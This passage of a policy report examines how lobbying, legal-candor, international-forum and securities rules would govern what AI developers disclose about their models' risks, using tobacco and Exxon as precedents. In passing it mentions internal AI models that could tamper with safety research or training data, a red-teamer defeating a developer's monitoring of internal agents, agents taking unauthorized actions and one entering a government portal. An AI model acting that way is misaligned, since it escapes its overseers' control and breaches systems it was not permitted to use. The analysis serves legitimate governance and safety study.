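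Lobbying law does little to help. In the United States and the European Union, companies must disclose that they are lobbying, but the rules barely cover what they tell officials.

### What counts as lobbying

The main federal lobbying law in the United States is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The Act defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication with members of Congress, their staff or certain senior federal officials, made on behalf of a client, about legislation, regulations, nominations or any other federal policy. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client. A person is a lobbyist only if they make more than one such contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who meets a cabinet secretary twice a year is therefore probably not a lobbyist under the Act.

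The EU's Transparency Register, shared by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, defines lobbying by its purpose. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) covers activities that aim to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making, including position papers and research that a company commissions. Registration is formally voluntary, but members of the Commission and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists, according to the Transparency Register's *Guidelines*.

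US and EU lobbying rules both exempt some kinds of reporting. In the United States, a communication is not lobbying if a statute compels it, or if it is a written answer to a covered official's request for specific information. The EU also exempts replies to "direct and specific requests" for facts, data or expertise. Neither has a general exemption for a company that voluntarily reports a danger.

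Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can guide a novice into a hospital's network, and the developer tells the White House. If the developer says nothing about policy, it is probably not lobbying. It is lobbying if it adds that the government should therefore restrict open-weight models, which its rivals make. The test result is equally useful to the government in both cases.

### What a filing contains

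In the United States, a lobbying firm or a company with its own lobbyists must register within 45 days of its first lobbying contact, or of taking on the work if that comes earlier. It then reports every quarter. The EU requires a single public entry, with an update at least once a year. The main fields come from the U.S. Code (2018) and the EU agreement:

| | US registration and quarterly reports | EU Transparency Register |
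|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The client, and any organization that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively helps direct the lobbying | The company, or the clients of a firm that lobbies for others |
| How much | Estimated income or expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000 | Estimated annual costs in a bracket, from under €10,000 to €10 million or more |
| Subject | General area and specific issues, with bill numbers where practicable | The EU proposals, policies or initiatives that the company is targeting |
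| People | Each lobbyist, with any senior federal or congressional posts in the previous 20 years | The person in charge of EU relations, and an estimate of staff time |
| Officials contacted | The house of Congress or the agency | Not part of the entry, though institutions may publish some meetings |
| What the company told them | Not required | Not required |

A company with the information to hand can complete the European form in 20 to 30 minutes, by the register's own estimate.

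Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, a Washington firm, filed a typical American *Lobbying Registration* (2025) after taking on Anthropic as a client in December 2025. The registration names four lobbyists and lists the earlier congressional jobs of two of them, but it describes the specific issues only as "Issues relating to safety, development and use of artificial intelligence." That description could cover a warning about a dangerous model, a request to weaken a safety law, or both. The firm's quarterly reports must give more detail about bills and include its income from Anthropic, but they don't have to describe what the lobbyists said.

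Under *2 USC 1609*, anyone who makes a spoken lobbying contact with a U.S. official must say, if the official asks, whether they are registered and who their client is. The statute does not give the official a right to learn what the client knows about its models.

### Does the European code require the whole truth?

The European rules come closer to requiring completeness. Registered lobbyists accept a code of conduct that requires the information they provide on registration and "subsequently administer in the framework of their covered activities" to be complete, accurate and not misleading. If this covers briefings for the Commission, as it might on a broad reading, a company that described its model's successful safety tests and left out the failures would break the code.

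The narrower reading is more likely. In the same sentence, lobbyists agree that the information can become public, which makes sense for a register entry but not for everything they say in a meeting. The register's secretariat also treats the provision as a matter of "data quality," according to the report of its meeting with the European Ombudsman (2023). Another part of the code bans lobbyists from obtaining decisions dishonestly, which would cover a lie and perhaps a deliberate half-truth. The secretariat can remove an offender from the register and ban it from returning for up to two years.

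The secretariat of the EU Transparency Register would struggle to enforce either rule against a frontier developer. It told the European Ombudsman that it cannot verify all the information from more than 12,000 registrants. A consumer group had complained about a consultancy and an association that campaigned against a food-labeling system. The same person had founded both, but their register entries did not link them. The Ombudsman's *Decision on how the Secretariat of the EU Transparency Register handled complaints* of February 2024 found that the secretariat had not investigated meaningfully, and called this maladministration. If the secretariat did not properly investigate a connection that anyone could find by searching for the founder's name, it is unlikely to discover that a company left out a failed test.

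### Lobbying inside an international forum

Neither regime covers most of the contacts that a company makes at a forum such as the UN Dialogue. The American law applies only to contacts with US officials, so a company that lobbied every other delegation in Geneva would have nothing to report under it. Its only mention of international organizations exempts their staff when they approach the US government in an official capacity.

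A private talk with a senior US official about the American position at the Dialogue would count as lobbying, because the law has no exception for meetings abroad. However, the law doesn't cover many career diplomats because they are too junior, and it exempts speeches that the UN streams to the public.

The European register covers lobbying of EU institutions "regardless of where" it takes place. It would cover a meeting that a developer arranged with a Commission official in Geneva to discuss changes to the AI Act, but not a chance conversation in the corridor. The secretariat says that merely attending an event generally doesn't count either. The register also doesn't cover an attempt to persuade Latvia's delegate to change Latvian policy. Countries can choose to apply the register's rules to their permanent offices in Brussels.

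The UN did not ask companies about their interests when they registered for the Dialogue, so other delegates could not look up how much a company was spending to influence the session.

### Four roles in one meeting

A developer at the New York session next May could speak in several capacities within an hour. It might argue for a higher threshold for reporting incidents, explain to delegates how a cyberattack test works, describe how it complies with the European Code, and help draft a standard format for safety reports. Each role has its own standard of honesty:

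| Role | May the company leave out unfavorable facts? | What honesty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Usually | Making no false statements, and being open about whom it speaks for |
| Expert witness | Not if they affect its opinion | Giving the full basis for the opinion, including its limits |
| Regulated party | Not if the regulator is entitled to them | Complete and accurate reports, even when they could lead to a penalty |
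| Co-author of the rules | Not if they affect the draft | Disclosing its interest in the result and any evidence about whether the rule would work |

The standard for experts comes from the courts. In England and Wales, an expert witness's duty to help the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying them, and the witness must consider facts that could weaken their own opinion. An engineer from a frontier developer often sounds like such a witness when addressing delegates, but has no comparable duty to them.

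For co-authors, the standard in the table is more of an ideal. Companies help write the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows an official "harmonized" standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman's annual report addressed shortcomings in transparency in how the EU adopts these standards for AI. A company that knows its model can pass a proposed test and still be dangerous should tell the other drafters, even if the test benefits the company.

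Delegates cannot easily tell whether a company is offering expertise or lobbying. If its representative says that current tests for loss of control are adequate, a delegate may take this as an expert's opinion, while the company's lawyers would defend it as advocacy.

### What a lawyer must tell a court

An advocate can argue for one side and still have a duty to disclose some things, as lawyers do. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, which follows a model that most American states have adopted, lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement to a court or offer evidence they know is false. They must correct an earlier statement that mattered to the case if it turns out to be false. They must also tell the judge about any binding precedent they know of that goes against their client, if the other side has not.

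In an ordinary trial, a lawyer does not have to give the court an impartial account, because the opposing side can usually present the facts that help its own case. But sometimes only one side is in court, as when a person seeks an emergency order before the opponent can respond. The lawyer must then disclose all known material facts that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse." *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, a legal commentary, explains that the judge is "wholly dependent" on that lawyer for the facts.

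In an international forum, civil society groups and rival companies can challenge a developer's views on regulation, but they don't have the results of its unpublished tests. It would be reasonable to let the developer argue for the policies it prefers, as long as it volunteers the material facts that only it has.

The same commentary cites legal authority that a lawyer can break the rule by making a claim without first investigating it reasonably. A similar standard for developers would partly answer the worry that a duty to disclose rewards companies for not looking for problems. A company could not tell a forum that its model was safe in Creole if it had never tested the model in that language.

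The comparison between developers and lawyers has limits. A judge decides the case and can punish a lawyer who misleads the court, while the UN Dialogue makes no binding decisions and cannot punish a developer that misleads it. Rules on confidential information also differ by jurisdiction. In Nebraska, lawyers must correct a false statement to a court even if that reveals a client's secrets, while the D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.3* makes an exception where the correction would reveal protected information. Developers would want a similar exception for their trade secrets.

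Some lawyers already owe these duties when they lobby. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.9* extends them to a lawyer who represents a client before a legislature or an agency that is making rules or policy. According to the rule's official comment, lobbyists who are not lawyers may face no such requirement. Two people could therefore lobby the same Washington agency for the same AI company under different standards of honesty. The rule probably would not apply to a lawyer at the Dialogue in Geneva, which is neither a legislature nor an agency.

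### How AI companies have lobbied

OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act is a well-documented early case. In September 2022, the company sent EU officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, although customers could put them to high-risk uses. Time magazine reported on the paper in June 2023, after the European Commission released it under freedom of information rules. Parliament's 2023 version of the Act did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk, though this does not prove that OpenAI's paper was the reason.

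The argument was defensible, and the EU eventually wrote separate rules for general-purpose models. But OpenAI later disclosed that it had finished training GPT-4, a much more capable model, in August 2022, the month before it sent the paper. An official deciding how to regulate general-purpose AI would have wanted to know what GPT-4 could do. An entry in the Transparency Register would have shown that OpenAI was lobbying on the AI Act, but not that it had a new model.

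By 2025, companies were taking different positions on safety laws. That August, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September and pointed out that it and other developers already did much of what the bill required.

AI developers and their executives have also spent money on elections. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws on AI. Twice a year, registered lobbyists must report their contributions to federal candidates and parties, but they don't have to include gifts to independent groups like these, which report to other authorities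 under separate rules.

### The right to petition

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances." This covers companies that want a law for selfish reasons. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken antitrust law by running a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, even if they wanted to destroy their competitors and had used deceptive publicity. A developer that campaigns for safety rules its rivals cannot meet would have the same defense.

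Governments can still require lobbyists to identify themselves. The Supreme Court upheld a lobbying law in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), after reading it narrowly, because Congress wanted to know "who is putting up the money, and how much." Modern filings cover similar information. A law that made lobbyists reveal what their clients knew would go much further and raise the problem of compelled speech.

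The agreement behind the EU's Transparency Register also preserves the right to petition the European Parliament. The American protection is less certain at an international forum, because the First Amendment refers to "the Government" and lower US courts have disagreed about whether the *Noerr* defense covers attempts to influence foreign governments. The UN could also set its own terms of entry, and tobacco-control bodies have limited the tobacco industry's involvement. But a forum that excluded every company with something to gain would lose most of the people who have seen the evidence.

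### When reporting a gap could hurt rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. Even a sensible safety rule can have this effect. If every developer must spend $20 million a year on testing, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily absorb the expense, but one with $40 million may have to close.

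In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on fear. Some of the facts fit this accusation. Anthropic supported SB 53, which required it to do things it mostly did already, and any competitor that did less would have to catch up. But the law's heavier duties fall only on large developers, so it is a poor way to keep out start-ups.

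Anthropic's position has also created political problems for the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors its public positions could expose it to investigations and worse treatment in government contracts. The company also said it had backed political groups and expected to continue. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, but the president had already publicly attacked Anthropic's chief executive. These risks make it less likely that Anthropic took its position to gain an easy commercial advantage.

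Neither argument settles what a government should do with a report from an interested company. A governance gap can be real even if the company reporting it would profit from closing it. But the company may describe the gap in a way that makes its preferred rule look like the only solution, or report the gaps that cause trouble for its rivals and leave out its own.

### A worked example: models that companies use internally

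Developers use their most capable models for their own research, sometimes for months before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines what outsiders can learn about this internal use. A model that helps train its successor could tamper with safety research or corrupt the training data, and people outside the company might not notice.

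A company that told the UN Dialogue there were no rules on internal use would be exaggerating, because California already requires confidential summaries. The European Code also requires model reports to describe how a company has used a model. But Charnock and colleagues found that neither the California law nor the Code specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose. An accurate report of this gap would mention what both already require.

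Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures covering what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. They would start with four questions, which they think would be very informative without placing much burden on companies:

- Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor its models for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models in areas such as cyberattacks?
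- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its system for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. A forum could use the public summary without setting up a confidential channel.

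Even the definition of internal use affects competitors differently. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can also use it. A narrower rule covering only unreleased models would most burden developers that hold back their strongest models and would barely affect one that releases everything immediately. A developer that releases everything might sincerely report the gap and still prefer the narrower rule.

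The costs would also be uneven. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come from setting up the system, with later reports costing relatively little for companies that already publish model cards and test results. That would make the rule more practical, but it also means a company with good paperwork could impose a larger cost on its rivals than on itself.

### How to judge a company's report of a gap

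Suppose a developer tells delegates in New York that governments should require regular reports on internal use of AI. The delegates can check several things, though not the developer's motives.

One difference is whether the company attaches evidence. "Internal use is dangerously unregulated" gives delegates very little information. It would be much more useful to tell them that an unreleased model writes part of the company's training code, often works for hours without a person steering it, and has only 60% of its changes reviewed by experts. Delegates could then decide that the gap matters and still reject the company's proposed rule. The company might have chosen its evidence selectively, and Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record.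 That may deter outright lies, but a statement can match the record and still leave readers with the wrong impression, as Anthropic's public estimate of its research speed-up did.

A report is also more convincing if it shows a gap in the company's own practice. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. If Anthropic cited that result to argue that every developer needs outside testing, it would be admitting a problem of its own. By contrast, Anthropic ran a 24-hour safety test before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely. A rule requiring every developer to do the same might be good, but Anthropic would have to change almost nothing to comply. If Anthropic proposed that rule, delegates could ask whether it would support a longer test than its current one.

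Courts give extra weight to some statements that go against the speaker's own interests. American federal courts, for instance, may accept a secondhand statement from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it. In AI, damaging statements are not always obvious. A company that calls its model dangerously capable may alarm regulators, but it also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. An admission that the company's monitoring missed a third of its agents' unauthorized actions has no such commercial appeal, so delegates should find it more credible.

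Delegates could also compare what the company tells different audiences. If it describes internal use as a serious danger in New York, it should not tell Congress that existing oversight is enough. This check would have been useful in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive was publicly calling for regulation while its paper to EU officials was still unpublished. He wanted licenses for the most powerful future models and the paper was about the Act's high-risk category, so the two positions were not strictly contradictory, but officials who heard only one had an incomplete picture of what OpenAI wanted. The check works only for statements that become public, and it would miss a company that is self-serving in the same way to every audience.

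A company with excellent internal controls may do badly on some of these tests because it has no embarrassing failures to report, so delegates should not assume that it is hiding something or trying to hurt its rivals. They could look for support for its claims from people with less to gain, such as Charnock and colleagues, who do not work for a frontier developer and identified much the same gap.

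The forum could reduce the problem further by asking for facts separately from proposals. Before the New York session, the co-chairs could send every developer the four questions about internal use and publish the answers. Companies could still argue for their preferred rules in their speeches. Since every developer would get the same questions, none could discuss only the gaps that hurt its rivals, though some might decline to answer.

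## What do other international bodies ask of the industries that take part?

International bodies that deal with harmful industries mostly ask companies who they are and who pays for them to attend. Some exclude an industry altogether. None of the four sets of rules discussed here requires a company to tell the forum what it knows about the dangers of its products. The tobacco treaty comes closest, because governments that join it must collect information from domestic manufacturers about the ingredients and emissions of their products.

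Forums became wary of industry partly because of tobacco and oil companies. Outsiders eventually obtained internal documents from both industries and could compare them with what the companies had said in public.

### Tobacco companies at the World Health Organization

In 1963, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994, the company's chief executive told Congress he believed it was not. The memo leaked, and U.S. lawsuits later forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of other documents.

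In 1999, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) appointed a committee of experts to search those documents for attempts to influence the organization. Its report, WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), concludes that the companies had worked for many years to subvert WHO's efforts against smoking. In 1988, for example, senior executives of Philip Morris met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan against 26 threats to the industry. WHO's tobacco program came first. The committee found several methods:

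- Companies worked through groups that looked independent. One document describes an association of tobacco growers as a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO."
- They secretly paid a temporary adviser to a WHO committee on pesticide safety.
- They lobbied another UN agency, the Food and Agriculture Organization, to treat tobacco's economic value as more important than its effects on health.
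- They spent millions of dollars trying to stop or influence a study of passive smoking and lung cancer by WHO's cancer agency, and used consultants to hide their role.

BMJ's *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies* reports that the International Life Sciences Institute, a scientific body with non-governmental status, received $40,000 from a Philip Morris vice president in 1993 for "services rendered."

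Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking* reports that Philip Morris admitted the Boca Raton meeting happened but denied that it was meant to undermine WHO. The plan's wording makes the denial hard to believe. However, the committee could not always tell whether a tactic had succeeded, and it relied on judgment rather than measurement in concluding that the companies caused significant harm.

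At WHO, the tobacco companies mainly hid their own involvement. Independent scientists had established decades earlier that smoking caused cancer, so WHO did not need the companies' files to know that. A rule requiring every speaker to disclose who was paying them would probably have exposed more of the companies' conduct than a duty to disclose known risks.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

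The oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, studied climate change from the 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes in January 2023, tested how accurate the company's scientists had been. It covered 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications, which contained 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

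Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the observed warming by no more than the statistical margin of error. Of the 16 projections, 10 (63%) were accurate. When they grouped projections from the same graph or table, 10 of 12 groups (83%) passed. They then repeated the test, adjusting for how much greenhouse gases and other factors had actually changed, because a good model can fail if its user guesses future emissions wrongly. With this adjustment, 75% passed whether they counted projections individually or in groups.

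A projection with wide error bars passes this kind of test more easily, so they also gave each one a skill score. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no warming scores below zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, against 69% for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. On average, Exxon's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in the independent projections.

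Exxon's public statements differed from its scientists' findings. Between 1979 and 1985, the company's scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, which was about right. Yet in 2004 the company still said that uncertainty limited anyone's ability to determine the human role in recent climate change, and in 2013 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent." The scientists had also calculated roughly how much carbon the world could emit while limiting warming to 2°C, but Supran and colleagues know of no occasion when Exxon warned investors or the public about that limit.

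ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion. Before the study came out, its spokesman told Michigan Public (2023) that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as disinformation. He did not address the study's details. The company also told Scientific American that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 peer-reviewed publications that it had made available to the public. University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that the company won a 2019 trial in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change. That case was about what it told investors, not the accuracy of its science. Two of the study's three authors disclose that they have provided expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. Anyone can check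 the study's calculations, because the documents are public.

The reply about publication is partly persuasive. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, so Exxon did not keep all its projections secret. Its scientists also knew about as much as academics did, so a government that wanted an accurate forecast in 1990 could have asked a university. Exxon's failing was that it cast doubt on its own staff's conclusions, and a rule against misleading statements would have dealt with that better than a duty to hand over data.

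The study does not examine what Exxon's representatives did at UN climate talks, so it has little evidence about international forums. The closest example is that one of the five papers was part of a 2001 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, and an Exxon scientist had contributed to it. That same year, ExxonMobil stated in a press release that there was "no consensus about long-term climate trends and what causes them."

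### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in 2005. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. The guidelines for applying it, in WHO (2013), start from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict." They advise governments to take these steps, among others:

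1. Meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible.
2. Refuse partnerships, and refuse voluntary codes that the industry offers in place of enforceable law.
3. Keep the industry's employees off any government body that sets tobacco or health policy, and off national delegations to the treaty's meetings. Staff of state-owned tobacco companies may not join delegations either.
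4. Make companies report regularly on production, market share, revenue, marketing, lobbying, philanthropy and political contributions, with protection for trade secrets.
5. Penalize companies that give false or misleading information.

The article therefore excludes the industry from policymaking, and governments question companies at home. The required reports cover business and lobbying. A separate part of the treaty makes governments collect information on what tobacco products contain and emit, and WHO advises governments to ask about ingredients and any changes to them. Under these rules, a manufacturer would have to reveal a new additive, but not necessarily its own research on what the additive does to smokers. Companies give this information to national authorities and don't have to present it to the treaty's conference.

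Governments have carried out little of this. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checked 155 countries against 24 of the guidelines' recommendations, using official reports, laws and other records up to January 2015. On average, countries had put 16% of the recommendations into practice, or about four each. They consistently neglected the ones that would have helped them monitor the industry. Where governments had acted because of the treaty, the rules typically covered only the health ministry, so a company could still approach the finance or trade ministry.

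The true figure may be higher, because some countries filed poor reports and Fooks and colleagues received only 15 replies when they emailed the 104 governments that said they had acted. But the study gave countries full credit for recommendations they had only partly followed. It also measured whether governments had adopted the rules, not whether the industry lost influence where they had. Still, even governments that had accepted a binding treaty mostly did not collect the information, which is a warning for anyone designing disclosure rules for AI.

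### How the World Health Organization screens companies

The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), which still applies in 2026, sets broader rules for WHO's own dealings with companies, charities, foundations and universities. An organization that wants to work with WHO goes through several stages.

An organization that wants to work with WHO first discloses its legal status, governance, assets, annual income, funding sources and main affiliations, along with any ties to the tobacco or arms industries. WHO staff then check this information against other sources, such as media reports and company records, and assess the risks of the proposed project, using a simpler procedure for low-risk cases. If the project goes ahead, WHO publishes a summary in an online register similar to a lobbying register. Member countries can see more, including the risk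 assessment.

WHO refuses to deal with the tobacco and arms industries. It works with other companies, but they cannot take part in its decisions, pay for its work on standards or lend it staff. An international business association can gain "official relations," the status that lets an organization attend WHO's governing meetings, but a single company cannot. Delegates from outside organizations at those meetings must declare their affiliations and jobs.

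WHO's rules for hearings are the most relevant to AI. At a hearing, companies can present evidence and positions and answer WHO's questions about them, but they do not join a debate. WHO publishes what they said wherever possible. A company still chooses what evidence to bring, because under the rules, outside organizations "may provide" their technical knowledge but are not required to.

Suppose the framework applied to the developer whose model can guide a novice into a hospital's network. The developer would have to report its income and funders, and WHO could warn it or end the relationship if it gave wrong information. But it could leave out the hospital test without breaking the rules on information, which cover the organization and not its products.

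There is little evidence about the framework's results. WHO commissioned an evaluation in 2019 and accepted its recommendations, according to WHO's *与非国家行为者交往* ("Engagement with non-State actors"). The evaluation covered how WHO had applied the framework and how this affected WHO's work, so it does not show whether companies had less influence afterward. G2H2, a network of civil society groups in Geneva, published an analysis that criticizes the framework for drawing no clear line on conflicts of interest outside tobacco and arms. A soft-drink company, for instance, is treated with "particular caution" rather than banned.

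### Affiliations at UN climate conferences

The UN's annual climate conferences admit fossil fuel companies and rely on disclosure. For the 2023 conference, COP28, organizers introduced a way for participants to disclose their affiliations. For COP30, in Brazil in November 2025, they also asked observers to name whoever was funding their attendance and to declare that their participation was in line with the goals of the climate treaties. UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* describes both of these requests as optional.

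Kick Big Polluters Out, a campaign against the fossil fuel industry's presence, said all non-government participants were "expected" to make these disclosures, which sounds stricter than the official wording. ANU's *Brazil is trying to stop fossil fuel interests derailing COP30* confirms that the disclosures were optional and did not cover lobbyists in national delegations.

That exception matters a great deal. At COP29, the year before, 6,209 people, or around 15% of those attending, did not disclose their affiliations, and Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* reports that more than 90% of them held national badges. At COP30, over half of the members of national delegations withheld or obscured their affiliations, according to Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30*. Russia, Tanzania, South Africa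 and Mexico disclosed none for delegates with a Party badge, the kind issued to a government's delegation. (The figures for the two years cover different groups, so they do not show that disclosure got worse.)

Kick Big Polluters Out counted 164 fossil fuel lobbyists with government badges at the conference in Brazil, about a tenth of the more than 1,600 that Transparency International cites for the whole event. Both groups want to limit the industry's role, and the totals depend on whom they call a lobbyist. Whatever the count, the rules let a company avoid revealing its funding by getting a badge from a friendly government.

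Before this year's conference, COP31, Transparency International wrote that the climate process still had no formal conflict-of-interest policy for fossil fuel participation. The registration rules don't require an oil company to share its climate research or disclose what it knows about the effects of its products.

### The IPCC's policy on its authors

The IPCC relies on experts for its reports, and some of them work for industry. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review of its procedures recommended one. The policy covers the panel's leaders, the main authors and review editors of its reports, and the professional staff who support them. Each person fills in a form listing relevant professional, financial and other interests, and the panel decides whether any of them amounts to a conflict.

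Working for an oil company does not automatically disqualify a scientist. The policy also distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest, so an author with firm views on climate change need not withdraw. The panel can keep an author who has a conflict only if the author's contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict. It must then disclose the conflict publicly and give its reasons.

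The panel therefore asks people to declare their interests but does not ask their employers what they know. An Exxon scientist would have to declare the job, but the policy would not require them to submit an unpublished Exxon projection. No systematic study appears to have examined whether the policy has made the reports less biased.

### What the four sets of rules require

| Rules | How they treat industry | What companies or their staff must provide | Must a company volunteer known dangers? |
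|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco treaty, Article 5.3 and guidelines | Exclude it from policymaking and delegations; governments question it at home | Business and lobbying reports, to national governments | No, though a separate part of the treaty covers product contents and emissions |
| WHO framework | Exclude tobacco and arms; label other companies and sometimes question them | Facts about ownership, income, funding and affiliations | No |
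| UN climate conferences | Label participants, with large gaps | Affiliation, which many delegates withhold; funding is optional | No |
| IPCC policy | Question individual experts | Personal interests relevant to the report | No |

### Would these rules suit AI developers?

AI developers differ from tobacco and oil companies in that many of their leaders have warned about their own products. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Cigarette makers rarely did anything similar. Liggett, one of the smaller American companies, acknowledged in 1997 that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, but it did so as part of a legal settlement with US states.

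This makes the developers more credible in general, but it does not show that they disclose specific dangers. A chief executive can warn the UN about superintelligence without mentioning that one of the company's agents entered a government portal in June. Exxon exaggerated the uncertainty about a danger its scientists had measured, but an AI company is more likely to talk about a large future danger and say nothing about a smaller, more embarrassing one it found last month. Delegates watching only for denial would miss that omission.

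A forum would also lose more by excluding AI developers than by excluding tobacco or oil companies. WHO could keep cigarette makers out because doctors and statisticians could study smokers without their help, and governments could get climate forecasts as good as Exxon's from universities. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they usually need the developer's consent to examine a model that only the developer's staff use. A forum without developers would lose the people who had seen tests of those internal models. Britain and the United States would lose the least, because their testing institutes already work with developers. A country without such an institute would lose one of its few chances to question developers in public.

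The principle behind Article 5.3 does not fit AI well either. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so a company that sells more of them does more harm. An AI model that helps a hospital find tumors can also help a criminal break into the hospital's computer systems. Developers and governments share an interest in preventing the criminal use, though they may disagree about how much testing is worth paying for. Their interests conflict more on specific questions, such as which incidents a company must report or who pays for testing.

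Separating hearings from decisions, as WHO does, would suit this mixture better than a ban. At the UN Global Dialogue, where companies now need little more than identification and a nomination letter, the co-chairs could call developers to a hearing, let delegates question them, and then let governments discuss priorities on their own. The IPCC's exception for unique contributions could help with technical drafting. If a developer's engineer is the only person who understands how a certain test works, the forum could keep the engineer on the drafting group and publicly disclose the conflict of interest. In both cases the forum would also have to require the relevant evidence, which WHO and the IPCC do not.

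Tobacco and climate also show how companies could get around such a requirement. A developer could fund a research institute whose staff speak as independent experts, let a trade association that has never seen a test result speak for it, or have its own employees attend as members of a national delegation. A disclosure duty that applied only to people with a company's name on their badges would not cover any of these speakers or delegates.

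## How does securities law make companies disclose risk?

Unlike the forums that mainly collect identifying information about companies, American securities law requires companies to disclose bad news about themselves on a schedule, in reports their executives sign. But the law is designed to protect people who buy shares, so a company generally has to report a public danger only if it could also cost shareholders money.

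The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, writes most of the detailed rules. The rules apply to companies whose shares trade publicly, such as Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet. A company that wants to go public must make similar disclosures in its prospectus, as Anthropic has begun to do. A developer that stays private normally does not file these reports, but it still may not defraud the people who buy its shares.

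### When a company has to speak

The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits a company from making a false statement about an important fact, or leaving out an important fact that its other statements need in order not to mislead. It does not make companies reveal everything that matters. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that silence is not misleading under the rule unless the company has a duty to disclose. That duty has to come from somewhere else, and three SEC rules are the most relevant to dangers from AI:

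- **Risk factors (Item 105).** Companies must discuss the material reasons why buying their securities would be speculative or risky, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *(Item 105) Risk factors*. They must explain how each risk affects the company or its shares.
- **Known trends and uncertainties (Item 303).** In a section where managers discuss the company's results, they must describe any trend or uncertainty they know of that has had, or is reasonably likely to have, a material effect on sales or income.
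- **Cyber incidents (Item 1.05 of Form 8-K).** A company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay, and the US attorney general can postpone the report to protect national security or public safety.

Item 105 has the widest scope because it can cover unlikely risks. Item 303 comes closest to the idea of a known risk because it depends on what managers know, but it excludes remote possibilities. A developer that saw a 1% chance of a catastrophe would probably list it as a risk factor and omit it from the discussion of known trends.

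The cyber rule is the only one of the three with a deadline measured in days, and it covers attacks on the company's own information systems. If a listed company's agent broke into a government portal, as OpenAI's did in Australia, the company would not have to file a report under this rule, because the system belonged to someone else. It also would not have to file one after learning that its model could guide a novice into a hospital's network, because no break-in has happened yet. Investors might read about either in the next quarterly report, which has to include updates to risk factors, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026).

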